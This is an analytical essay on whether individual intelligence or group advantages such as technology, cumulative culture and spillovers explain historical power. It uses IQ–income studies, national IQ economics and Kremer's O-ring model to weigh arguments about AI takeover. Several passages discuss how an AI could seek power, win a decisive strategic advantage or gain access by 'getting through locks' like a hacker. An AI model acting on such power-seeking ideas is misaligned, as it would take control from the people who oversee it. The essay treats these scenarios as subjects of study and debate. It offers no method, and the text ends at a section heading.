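# Individual intelligence and group technological advantage in historical contests for power, and what they imply for advanced AI

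## Two comparisons: the clever person and the better-equipped group

Arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take control from humans often appeal to history, and they use two kinds of comparison. An individual-level comparison is between people in one society, who share its technology and institutions but differ in ability. A group-level comparison is between whole societies, armies or organisations, which may differ in technology, numbers and institutions. The two tend to lead to different conclusions, because very intelligent people rarely hold great power, while groups with better technology have often displaced their rivals.

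Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer born in 1771, pioneered the high-pressure steam engine. In February 1804 his locomotive hauled ten tons of iron along a Welsh tramroad. He went bankrupt in 1811 and left for the mines of Peru in 1816. *Trevithick, Richard 1771*, the Science Museum Group's biography, reports that he returned to England penniless in 1827 but kept inventing, with a last patent in 1832. He died at Dartford the next year. His fellow workers carried him to a pauper's grave, according to the inscription on his memorial stone, which is reproduced in Kent County Council's *Stone to Richard Trevithick Upper Burial Ground, East Hill, Dartford*.

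The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, contrasts that death with Britain's success in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He credits the country's many people like Trevithick with helping it set up a global empire. Trevithick gained little from his skill, and much of the benefit went to the country instead, which economists call a spillover. Cornwall was well suited to spillovers because competing mining firms shared their technical knowledge, as Nuvolari (2004) describes in *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution*. He argues that such sharing was a crucial source of innovation in early industrialisation.

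### Patel's argument

Patel wrote his essay after someone pressed him on what he meant by intelligence. He argues informally, but his reasoning comes to roughly these premises and a conclusion:

1. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, then Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin are the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin was the most intelligent person in history. That definition has turned intelligence into power.
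2. If intelligence is instead skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people do not have the most of it. Patel suspects that extreme power correlates with this skill even more weakly than with height.
3. A person's power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of other people to collaborate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives him authority.
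4. Between nations, intelligence matters much more. Patel takes this from the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ correlates modestly with income among individuals and strongly with outcomes among nations.
5. Spillovers explain the difference. Smarter societies cooperate more, save more, and can coordinate to build things like semiconductors.
6. Developers are making AI systems smarter by training them on specific, economically valuable tasks such as coding, and skill at such tasks does not correlate strongly with power.
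7. So the right mental model of advanced AI is that automated firms will outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways". A single AI outthinking everyone is the wrong one.

Patel presents the conclusion as his impression. He also grants that an AI could seek power, since a digital mind could in principle have whatever skills and drives Trump has.

The essay has little on the step from nations of people to firms made of AIs. An earlier piece by Patel, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), covers some of it by imagining a company in which all the workers and managers are AIs. He complains that most people focus on how smart each model will be and overlook the collective advantages AIs will have. These advantages come from being digital, not from raw IQ, because developers can copy AIs, merge them and run them in greater numbers.

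Trevithick is a slightly awkward illustration of the fifth premise. Patel lists cooperation, saving and coordination as spillovers, whereas Trevithick gave Britain an invention that other people could use. A country might gain one kind of benefit without the other.

### Measuring intelligence and power separately

The definition of intelligence that caused problems for Patel is respectable. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), writing about the possible consequences of advanced AI, adopt it from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter had reviewed definitions from across the cognitive sciences and found that they converged on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Muehlhauser and Salamon call this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. It suits machines well because it doesn't require consciousness or resemblance to a human mind.

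If intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, it cannot explain who ends up powerful. Power is the ability to bring about what one wants, including against the resistance of others, so under this definition "intelligence gives power" means only that people who can get what they want can get what they want. No historical case could count against that claim. Anyone who rose to the top would count as intelligent for having done so, and Trevithick, who petitioned Parliament for a grant in his last years, would count as less intelligent because Parliament refused.

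A defender of the definition can point to the words "wide range of environments". Stalin reached his goals in one environment, with a party and a secret police at his disposal, and he might have done poorly in most others. On this reading, the definition refers to how well a person would do on average across many different situations, which need not match the power that person actually holds. This is a fair reply, but nobody can test heads of state in this way. In practice, people judge them by what they achieved, which makes the argument circular again.

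To test the claim, a researcher has to measure intelligence and power independently. Intelligence then means skill at reasoning, learning and solving problems, as far as tests measure it. Measures of power could include the offices people hold, the number of people who obey them, or the resources they control. The correlation between intelligence and power could then turn out to be strong, weak or absent.

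Comparisons between groups need the same precaution. A claim about better-equipped groups is informative only if the equipment (ships, guns, steel, administrative records) can be described independently of who won. Otherwise it is easy to argue in a circle, calling a society "more advanced" because it conquered and then explaining the conquest by its advancement.

### Power over people, power to do things, and granted power

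The word "power" covers at least two abilities, which the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. One person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things the second would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich gains power to do things, as do the patients who recover, and no one has to lose any. Power over others requires someone who is subject to it, but it need not be sinister. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. When power over someone is illegitimate, he calls it domination.

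A steam engine gives its owner the power to drain a mine or move iron, whereas an empire is power over people. Patel's sentence about Trevithick's Britain goes from the engine to the empire and leaves out much of the history between them. Bales describes how, in general, the first kind of power can lead to the second. A party that seeks the means to do things may take resources that others needed, or may use its new abilities to control them. It may also just trade with them. War is costly even for the victor, and Bales notes that nations sometimes get the products of another nation's labour more cheaply by buying them.

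Another distinction is between inherent and granted power, which *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, takes from a fantasy novel by Patrick Rothfuss. Inherent power is part of oneself, while granted power exists because other people obey, trust, pay or legally recognise its holder. A sprinter's speed is inherent, but a billionaire's fortune is mostly granted, since it consists of banks and companies that respond to a particular signature or password. The essay compares having granted power to being the key to a world full of locks, and describes intelligence as the ability to get through locks that nobody made for you, as a hacker does. It argues that a sufficiently superior intelligence could gain power that way in a sudden leap, but is doubtful that any individual has made so drastic a leap since humans first set up systems of privilege.

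Other people grant almost all the power of political office, which is why Patel's third premise emphasises legitimacy so heavily. Weapons are harder to classify, because a rifle can kill someone who doesn't recognise the shooter's authority, but a commander can use an army of riflemen only as long as they obey.

### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument four years before Patel. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) disputes an argument that often opens introductions to AI risk, that humans came to dominate other species because they were more intelligent, so anything more intelligent than humans will come to dominate them. She thinks this argument is wrong about the source of human success.

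Grace compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can send for drinks from across the oceans, along with furniture, electronics and information. Grace grants that much of Bob's power came from intelligence, but it was the intelligence of Alice and the people who lived in the time between them. Bob inherits cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools built up over generations, beyond what one person could invent alone. He also lives among people who coordinate far better, through global banking and instant messaging, whereas Alice's best chance of large-scale cooperation is an occasional meeting of several tribes.

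Alice and Bob belong to different societies, so the contrast between them is between groups. Grace also claims that within a single society, geniuses live much like everyone else. Their work lets them buy somewhat more of the technology on sale to everyone, but a person twice as clever as anyone else does not get to use technology that is twice as good.

Grace then considers how much a single very clever newcomer could add. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. The brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it, but this "did not reduce it to an afternoon". Grace thinks it plausible that certain people saved the project from needing twice as many person-years, though she mostly has in mind people who ran it rather than those who did the science. She argues that if a hundred thousand people working together sometimes produce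 astonishing weapons, then anyone who expects an entity "somewhat smarter than a person" to produce better ones is comparing it with one person instead of the whole group, and is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

She makes an exception for work that depends on the few best people in a field. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine but none can solve a ten, then human society cannot solve a ten either. The first AI to solve one would surpass all of humanity at this work while being only slightly better than the best mathematician.

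Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. But much of what people can do with that information depends on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or give them legal rights, and humans may decline to do these things for AI. She argues that we should not expect an AI to match the achievements of a society unless it is itself on the scale of a society.

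Her argument and Patel's both attribute power to the group rather than the individual, but they explain the group's advantage differently. In Patel's, successful nations have smarter people, who benefit one another. In hers, Bob's neighbours don't have to be smarter than Alice's, because their advantage comes from being born later and inheriting more from earlier generations.

### Yudkowsky and the human brain

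*The Power of Intelligence* is a classic statement of the opposing view, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. It begins millions of years ago, with predators and prey in an arms race of claws, shells and venom that no species could win. The ancestors of humans had none of these things. Yudkowsky writes that an observer at the time would have laughed at the idea that such soft creatures might one day cut stone, let alone set off a nuclear explosion or alter DNA. Humans did all this with their brains, which also enabled them to tame fire, cultivate wheat, cure smallpox and walk on the Moon. Yudkowsky thinks people underrate intelligence because they cannot picture how one thing could do so much.

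He also answers people who think success takes more than intelligence. He writes that the word makes them think of book learning, such as the chess grandmaster who can't get a date or the professor who would be lost outside a university. He uses it for what separates humans from mice, which includes charisma, because charisma resides in the brain. He argues that guns do not defeat intelligence, because intelligent creatures invented them. To the question of where an AI would get money, he replies that the first humans did not find money either. Humans imagined it into existence, and it lasts because people keep believing in it.

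Yudkowsky and Patel therefore disagree partly about what "intelligence" means. Yudkowsky includes the social abilities that Patel counts as power, so Patel's remark that physicists do not run the world doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about why humans, rather than other animals, dominate the planet. Yudkowsky attributes this to the human brain, while Grace attributes it mostly to what people share with one another. Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and other species also involves a wider gap than any in recorded history, where the conquerors and the conquered had the same kind of brain.

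These comparisons bear on how likely an AI takeover is, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Bales distinguishes this from two other dangers, that a group of humans might use AI to seize power and that the world might grow so complex that people could no longer shape it. One way AI could take over is by gaining what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If no AI system had such a lead, several might compete for power, and humans might find allies among them. Patel does not discuss whether firms that outcompeted everyone would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

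History can inform these arguments if we know what gave the winning group its advantage in each case, and whether AI systems have the same thing or are likely to get it. The advantage might have come from cleverer members, more inherited knowledge, better weapons, greater numbers, local allies, or something else.

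## What higher test scores bring a person: earnings, office and command

Researchers have compared people's intelligence test scores with their later careers since the early twentieth century. Almost all of them measured things that tend to accompany power, such as income, occupation and leadership, rather than power itself. They usually report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two quantities rise and fall together. At 1, a person's test score would predict the other measure exactly, and at 0 it would not help predict it at all.

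### Schooling, jobs and pay

Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reprints his 2007 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). He used only longitudinal studies in which people took a test at least three years before researchers recorded their socioeconomic success. Testing people first matters because a demanding career might itself improve their scores. He also left out studies confined to college students or to the employees of one organisation. People in such groups have similar ability, which makes the correlation between scores and success look weaker than it is in the whole population. That left 49 data sets with intelligence scores, all from Western countries and 36 from the United States.

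Strenze puts the most trust in studies in which people took the test before age 19 and researchers looked at their careers when they were in their thirties or older. In these studies, intelligence correlated at 0.56 with education, 0.45 with occupational level and 0.23 with income. The raw correlation with income was 0.19, which Strenze raised because random errors in tests and surveys make real relationships look weaker. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for statistically, so test scores account for nearly a third of the variation in education but only about 5 per cent of the variation in income.

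The correlation between test scores and income was almost zero among people aged 20 to 24, perhaps because many of the ablest were still studying or had only just started work. It rose to 0.31 for people in their late thirties and was somewhat lower at older ages. Strenze found no clear trend over the twentieth century.

Parents' status predicts a person's success about as well as intelligence does. An index of parents' education, occupation and wealth correlated at 0.55 with a person's own education, 0.38 with occupation and 0.18 with income. Strenze concludes that intelligence is a powerful predictor of success, but not an overwhelmingly better one than parental status or school grades. In most of the studies he reviews, intelligence and family background each predict success even after researchers control for the other.

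People with higher scores may do better partly because institutions select people by test scores, and not only because of the ability the tests measure. American colleges admit students partly by their scores on the SAT and ACT, which correlate strongly with IQ tests, and some employers test applicants. Strenze calls this the "credentialist" explanation and says there is very little direct research on it. If this explanation is right, some of the power that comes with a high score is granted by the institutions that choose to select on it.

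### Leadership

Leadership is closer to power than a salary is. In *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled 151 independent samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for the narrow range of ability in many samples. The correlation was stronger when researchers measured intelligence by other people's impressions than when they used written tests. People may therefore become leaders partly because others think they are clever.

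Strenze lists separate figures from the same meta-analysis. Intelligence correlated at 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, at 0.33 with the productivity of the group one leads, and at only 0.17 with how well other members rate one's leadership. A leader's intelligence therefore seems to benefit the group's output more than the leader's own standing in it, a small example of the spillovers that Patel describes. Strenze also lists a correlation of just 0.07 with success in negotiation. That figure comes from only five studies with 862 people in total, but it is striking because negotiation looks like an obvious way to turn intelligence into influence.

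### What a correlation of 0.2 implies

It is easy to misjudge what a weak correlation means for people at the extremes, so an example may help. Suppose that intelligence and power both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and correlate at 0.2, roughly the figure for income. We can measure both in standard deviations, a unit of spread equal to 15 points on most IQ tests. A person's expected power is then

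expected power = 0.2 × intelligence,

where both quantities count standard deviations above or below the average.

People 3 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, a level that about one person in 740 reaches, are on average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in power. That is about the 73rd percentile, which gives them more power than most people but not enough to be considered powerful.

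The same formula also predicts intelligence from power. Someone who is one in a million in power is about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. Such people are on average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, which is about the 83rd percentile, so about five pupils in a class of thirty would be at least as intelligent.

The table applies this method to the measured correlations, treating each outcome as if it followed a bell curve.

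| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Expected percentile of someone 3 standard deviations up in intelligence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 95th | Strenze |
| Occupational level | 0.45 | 91st | Strenze |
| Leadership | 0.27 | 79th | *Intelligence and leadership* |
| Income | 0.23 | 75th | Strenze |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 58th | Strenze |

These are averages, and individuals vary widely around them, so it is not surprising that a brilliant engineer like Trevithick died poor. With a correlation of 0.2, people of equal intelligence differ in power almost as much as the whole population does (their standard deviation is 0.98 instead of 1).

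Intelligence still improves the odds of reaching the very top, but they remain tiny. In the example, someone 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence has about one chance in 90,000 of being in the most powerful one-millionth of people, eleven times the usual chance. Only about 2 per cent of the people at that level of power would be more than 3 standard deviations above average in intelligence.

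### Chief executives

An example with bell curves might fail at the extremes, where real distributions often behave differently. Sweden has unusually good data on people near the top, because for decades it required young men to take a series of tests before military service. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) matched those records to the later careers of about 1.3 million men, of whom 26,000 became chief executives of companies large or small. The records covered cognitive ability, height and "noncognitive ability", which is roughly temperament and social skill. An online post, *Estimating Returns to Intelligence vs Numbers, Strength and Looks*, proposes a similar comparison for politicians and media personalities, to find out how much control intelligence brings.

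The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of the population on the three traits combined. About 65,000 men in the sample scored at least as high, more than twice the number who ever ran a company of any size. Noncognitive ability most distinguished the chief executives from people in other highly skilled professions. Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits appear necessary for reaching the top but not sufficient.

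The pay of large-company chief executives was much more exceptional than their traits. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2014), the working paper that preceded the article, reports that they were in the top 0.2 per cent for pay. Their traits could explain less than a quarter of the gap between their pay and the population's.

Chief executives are also people who wanted the job. Science Norway reports that Knüpfer and his colleagues think many of the cleverest people may not find the pressure and uncertainty worth the money. If so, the data understate what such people could achieve if they tried, which is important when estimating what a very capable agent that did seek power could get.

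### Top earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examined how clever high earners are, using data on 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the conscription test. Its abstract, quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2023), reports that ability and wages were strongly related overall. Above about €60,000 a year, though, average ability levelled off at around 1 standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them.

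The study also found a similar but weaker plateau for occupational prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to differences in their cognitive ability. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as finding no evidence that people with extraordinary wages are "more deserving" than people who earn half as much. That conclusion goes further than the data, since people may deserve high pay for things the test didn't measure. The University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledges that the results cover only cognitive skills and only men in Sweden.

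With Strenze's correlation of 0.23, the top 1 per cent of earners would average only about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. The Swedish top earners average one standard deviation above it, so they are cleverer than the pooled studies would predict. But the richest among them are no cleverer than the merely well-off.

The plateau may not be real. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, a reply to the study, reports nearly the opposite result, that the link between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top, whether one looks at the earnings of able people or the ability of high earners. The study of chief executives also fits poorly with a plateau, because their pay rose roughly in a straight line with their traits, though the correlation was fairly low.

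A test without enough hard questions might also create a false plateau, because it gives the same score to the very able and the extraordinarily able. A commenter on Grace's essay similarly says that studies usually measure IQ only up to 130 and that most very high earners probably score above that. Such a ceiling can't explain much of the Swedish result. If top earners truly averaged 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, with the usual spread, and the test could register nothing above 2, their measured average would still be about 1.0. A ceiling could hide a slight rise among the richest, but it could not make a group with a typical IQ above 130 look like one with an average of 115.

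None of these samples contains many people with great power. A sample of 59,000 would usually include nobody who is one in a million by any given measure. Income is also a poor guide to power at that level, since a head of government may earn less than a surgeon, and someone can command an army on an officer's salary. The studies show how intelligence relates to doing well in an orderly society, and we have to extrapolate to presidents and dictators.

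### Grace's list, and whether people differ enough

Grace uses evidence of this kind to argue that intelligence may not be an overwhelming advantage. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She says that elected representatives are only modestly cleverer than average, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world". She adds that people often become rich and famous by displaying intelligence, as comedians and novelists do, and less often by using it to make decisions, as engineers do. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, one might expect the reverse.

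The income figures on this list are consistent with the studies above. Mensa is weak evidence, because people can join a club for company or puzzles without wanting to run anything. Grace acknowledges that the pattern among comedians and engineers may just reflect which fields give most of their rewards to a few stars.

The main objection is that humans are too alike for these comparisons to show much. A reply in the forum discussion *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* argues that most people are at about the same level compared with Gila monsters, which would explain why money and connections decide who wins among humans. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would have no near-equals, and the reply likens its position to Einstein learning chess by playing against five-year-olds.

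The objection has a good statistical basis. Strenze left out samples of college students because a narrow range of ability weakens a correlation, and the objection treats the whole human species as such a sample. Extending the straight line from the worked example far beyond the human range would not help either. It would imply that a mind must be about 24 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence before its expected power reaches the one-in-a-million level. No test can measure such a mind, and nobody knows whether the line would stay straight that far out. Even among Swedish wage earners, researchers disagree about whether it bends up or down near the top.

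Grace replies that humans are not so alike. In chess, she says, the best and worst players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. A player with a 400-point lead scores about ten times as much as the opponent, and one with a 2,000-point lead about 100,000 times as much. She estimates that amateurs rate perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. Computers also took decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s and world-champion level in 1997.

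This is a fair answer to the claim that human differences are trivial, but it depends on a shaky estimate of the rating for random play, which Grace takes from guesses on a chess forum. If random play is 400 points below the weakest human players, the range among humans is five times that distance, but if it is 2,800 points below them, the human range is the smaller of the two. The range among humans also reflects years of practice, so it doesn't show that players' general intelligence differs by nearly as much.

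More importantly, her comparison is between human play and weaker play, whereas the objection is about minds above human level. Some tasks leave no room to improve on human performance (nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses), while others may leave a great deal. Grace says she doesn't know how far chess ratings could rise before play became perfect.

Chess also gives both players the same pieces. Grace asks whether greater intelligence will win out over time against someone who starts with more money, allies and legal rights, and she knows of no theoretical reason to expect that it always will. A closer analogy would be a chess game in which the stronger player starts without a rook or a queen. The result would depend on both the skill gap and the size of the handicap.

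## Why skills pay more across nations than within them

Garett Jones, the economist whose work on nations Patel cites, calls the contrast between individuals and countries "the paradox of IQ" in *Hive Mind* (2015). Within a country, people with higher test scores earn only slightly more than average, but the tenth of nations with the lowest scores are about one-eighth as rich and productive as the tenth with the highest.

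### One per cent and six per cent

In *IQ in the Production Function*, Jones and Schneider (2010) compared the wages of immigrants in the United States with the average IQ of their home countries. Wages were about 1 per cent higher for each extra point in the home country's average IQ. Studies of individuals give similar results, even in poor places. In rural Pakistan, people who scored one standard deviation (15 points) higher on an abstract pattern-finding test earned 13 per cent more, according to research that Jones (2011) cites in *National IQ and National Productivity*.

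Immigrants working in one economy share the same roads, laws and machines, so the remaining differences in their wages should reflect what they brought with them. This comparison assumes that migrants resemble the people they left behind, which is doubtful, since moving abroad takes money, determination and usually a visa.

Jones and Schneider compared countries' average IQ with their output per worker. Each additional IQ point was associated with 6 to 7 per cent more output, as Jones reports in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*. Over 15 points this compounds to about 150 per cent more output per worker, whereas the same difference between individuals is associated with wages about 15 per cent higher.

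Jones and Schneider also calculated that if skill affected only the wages of the people who have it, differences in national IQ would account for about one-sixth of the inequality in log income between countries. The other five-sixths might come from spillovers, as Jones argues, or from causes unrelated to skill.

The puzzle is why an extra point in test scores appears to be worth six times as much to a country as to an individual. Patel describes the paradox as a weak correlation among individuals and a strong one among nations, but that contrast could arise without spillovers. A person's income depends heavily on luck, health and choice of career, which obscure the effect of ability, but much of this cancels out in an average over millions of people. Scores could therefore correlate weakly with income among individuals and strongly among countries even if a point were worth exactly 1 per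 cent of income in both cases.

### Saving, cooperation, voting and learning

Jones proposes several ways one person's skill could benefit others, including through saving. Psychologists who reviewed two dozen studies found that people with higher IQs were more patient in almost all of them. Patient people save more, and their savings pay for machines and buildings that make other workers more productive. Jones reports a correlation of 0.64 between a nation's average IQ and the size of its capital stock relative to its output. This effect should be strongest in a country closed to foreign capital, because in an open one, people who save little can still get machines and buildings by borrowing from countries where people save more.

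The evidence on cooperation comes mostly from experiments. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat in every round. A player gains more by cheating in any single round, but both do better over time if they keep cooperating. Jones collected dozens of these experiments from American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more for every 100 points on their university's average SAT score. Universities differ in many other ways, so comparing them has some of the same problems as comparing countries. A study of trainee truck drivers is more convincing because they all attended the same school. Trainees with higher IQs were more trusting and more trustworthy.

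Two experiments by researchers at Vanderbilt University show why cooperation might matter more to a group than to its cleverest member. In one, students haggled over the price of tin, and those with higher scores on a business school admission test did no better. In the other, pairs of students negotiated a complicated contract between a shopping mall developer and a department store, and pairs with higher average scores found more ways to increase the total value of the deal. Jones describes this as growing the pie instead of grabbing a bigger slice. The difference may help explain why Strenze lists only a tiny correlation between intelligence and success in negotiation, if the studies behind it mostly measured each negotiator's share.

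The argument about voting is weaker. Bryan Caplan and Stephen Miller found that Americans who did better on a vocabulary test were more likely to favour free markets and free trade. Jones infers that a cleverer electorate would choose policies that make a country richer. This assumes that the policies work and that voters decide them. Jones notes that China's economy grew rapidly particularly after Mao, and that the poorer countries with fairly good test scores tend to be formerly communist. In these countries, people's skills did not get them better policies for decades. Another economist, Collins, in *Jones on IQ and productivity*, generally accepts the saving and cooperation channels but is less sure of the rest.

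People may also learn from their colleagues and neighbours. Cornwall's mining firms learned from one another by sharing technical knowledge, and Jones suggests that people might pick up the habit of saving from those around them. He writes that it is usually better to be a less skilled bee in a productive hive than a highly skilled bee in an unproductive one. That seems right, but a productive group may owe its success to its tools and rules as well as to its members' skill. Jones's 2011 paper mentions learning from others only in passing and gives less evidence for it than for the other channels.

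### Kremer's O-ring model

The most developed explanation comes from the economist Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). His model is named after a part of the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. One failure can ruin many other products too. A company with an excellent design, factory and accounts can still fail because of bad marketing.

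Kremer defines a worker's skill, *q*, as the share of the product's value that one can expect to survive that worker's task. A *q* of 0.95 could mean that the worker does the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and ruins the product the other 5 per cent. For a process with *n* tasks,

expected output = *k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*,

where *k* is the amount of capital, α governs how strongly output depends on capital, and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. The important part is that the skills multiply. Suppose a product takes 50 steps and workers get each one right 99 per cent of the time. All 50 succeed in 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5 per cent, of attempts. If workers get each step right 95 per cent of the time, all 50 succeed in only about 7.7 per cent of attempts. A drop of four percentage points in each worker's reliability has cut output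 to about an eighth.

Capital widens the gap. Careless workers waste expensive equipment, so firms give more of it to careful ones. If capital costs the same everywhere and its owners receive the commonly assumed third of revenue, the eightfold difference becomes about 22-fold.

Firms in this model also put workers of similar skill together. Suppose two workers have a *q* of 1, two have a *q* of 0.5, and each firm's output is the product of its two workers' skills. If the two better workers work at the same firm, the two firms produce 1 and 0.25, for a total of 1.25. If each firm has one of each, both produce 0.5, for a total of 1. A firm whose other workers are excellent loses the most from a bad one, so it will pay the most for another excellent worker.

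This explains large gaps between countries, but it also predicts large wage gaps within them. A worker with a *q* of 0.99 should earn several times as much as a compatriot with a *q* of 0.95, and Jones's paradox is that such differences are small. Jones solves this by adding a second kind of work, which he calls the Foolproof sector, where two mediocre workers can replace one excellent worker. Examples include gardening, house cleaning and basic accounting.

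Less skilled workers choose Foolproof jobs because they would earn far less in an O-ring firm. Some highly skilled workers also take Foolproof jobs, and since they can move freely between the sectors, they must earn the same in both. Less skilled workers in Foolproof jobs therefore earn less only in proportion to their skill. In the example with 50 steps, a worker with a *q* of 0.95 earns 0.95/0.99, or 96 per cent, as much as a compatriot with a *q* of 0.99. But in a country where nobody has a *q* above 0.95, the O-ring sector produces only an eighth as much per worker as it would with workers at 0.99, even before counting the effect of capital, and this lowers everyone's wages, including those of gardeners.

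The model can explain the paradox without assuming that rich countries have some mysterious advantage, but that does not show the explanation is correct. Jones admits that his stark assumptions make it "too easy" to explain the gaps between countries. The model also does not specify how *q* relates to test scores. A worker's error rate depends on training, supervision, fatigue and the state of the equipment, and a point of IQ might change that rate a great deal or hardly at all.

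Kremer cites a study of early twentieth-century textile mills in which one worker in New England did as much as 1.5 British workers or nearly six Japanese, Indian or Chinese workers, even though the mills used the same equipment everywhere. Japan now has some of the highest test scores and incomes in the world, so whatever held back its mill workers was not permanent.

A weak link can also be an input, such as electricity. A factory full of careful workers will still lose its output if the power fails. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents a model in which industries depend on one another's products, so problems at any point in the chain can greatly reduce output. The model can produce 50-fold differences in income between countries.

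### The quality of the national IQ data

Jones's estimate for countries depends on data that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen gathered from published IQ studies in 81 countries. Rebecca Sear criticised national IQ datasets in 2022. *Intelligence, Human Capital, and Economic Growth* (Jones and Schneider, 2006) used and defended the data, but several of the data's weaknesses are already apparent from that paper.

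Lynn and Vanhanen relied on a single study for 36 of the 81 countries. The studies used different tests, given between the 1910s and the 1990s, so Lynn and Vanhanen adjusted the results to make them comparable. For example, they raised Iran's score from 80 to 84, assuming that Iranians had gained two points a decade since a 1957 test. They also estimated scores for 104 countries without studies, sometimes by assuming that members of a racial group have the same average IQ wherever they live. Jones and Schneider rejected those estimates and also excluded 11 of the original 81 countries, mostly because the samples were too small, of unknown size, or made up of emigrants.

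Lynn and Vanhanen defend the use of single studies by noting that, where a country has several, their results correlate at 0.94. This is reassuring about random error, but less so about errors that all the studies in a country share, such as those caused by children's unfamiliarity with tests. Some samples were also just typical classrooms, which do not represent a country where many children are out of school. Researchers who studied arsenic poisoning in Bangladesh replaced "apple" with "mango" and "piano" with "flute" in a standard test, but were still unwilling to report their results as IQ points because nobody had calibrated the test for Bangladeshis.

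Jones and Schneider ran 1,330 regressions to test whether national IQ predicts economic growth, each accounting for a different set of other influences. It did in nearly all of them, and each additional IQ point was associated with 0.11 percentage points more growth a year. This rules out many simple alternative explanations. But every regression used the same IQ data for at most 51 countries, so they are not 1,330 separate pieces of evidence, and a bias in the scores would affect them all.

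### Wealth, schools and health

Even with perfect data, it would be hard to tell whether high scores make countries rich or wealth raises scores. Average scores in industrialised countries rose by two or three points a decade in the second half of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Bayesian Investor's *Hive Mind* (2016), a review of Jones's book, notes this as a hint that high IQ is a result of wealth. The reviewer thinks the best evidence against that is that Hong Kong and Taiwan had high scores in the 1960s, before they became rich. Jones also finds that IQ scores from before 1970 predict how fast countries' productivity grew between 1960 and 1995.

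Later wealth cannot have caused earlier scores, so these are good replies to the simplest version of the objection, but they do not rule out a common cause. A government that ran good schools and hospitals in 1960 might have both raised children's scores then and helped the economy grow afterwards.

Schooling and health affect scores. Jones and Schneider cite estimates that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 4 points. In Kenya, scores rose almost three times as fast between 1984 and 1998 as they typically do in industrialised countries, apparently because parents were more literate, families were smaller, and children were healthier and better fed. In one part of the Philippines, lead in the blood may have lowered the average score of children in a study by about 15 points, according to Jones. He associates a difference of that size with a 150 per cent rise in productivity.

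None of this evidence shows innate differences between nations. Jones says his book is not designed to explain why national scores differ, and he expects better nutrition and public health to raise them. Genes influence differences in intelligence among people who grow up in similar conditions, but this does not explain why groups in different conditions have different averages. In Kremer's model, even nations of identical people can end up with different levels of skill. When employers cannot see a worker's exact skill, studying pays off more if other people study too, so a well-educated country and a badly educated one may both stay as they are. *Should-Read* (DeLong, 2018) reprints the passage in which Kremer draws this conclusion.

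Inferring the effects of individual skill from national averages is also a mistake, known as the ecological fallacy. Suppose two countries' average scores differ by 15 points, and the higher-scoring one has honest courts and two and a half times the income per person. Within each country, people who score 15 points higher earn 15 per cent more. If the courts account for the rest of the income gap, raising scores in the poorer country by 15 points would raise its income by about 15 per cent, not 150.

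### Evidence from school tests

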